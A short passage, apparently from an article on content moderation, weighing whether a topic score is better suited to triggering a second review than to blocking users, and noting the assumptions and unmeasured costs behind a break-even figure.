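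These figures suggest that a topic score is a reasonable basis for a quick second check but a poor one for blocking a user. The break-even figure of 81 assumes an invented mix of traffic, and Gao's audit didn't measure what reviews and blocked replies cost. An operator would need to measure the traffic mix and these costs on its own service, and count false alarms separately for people who work on dangerous topics.
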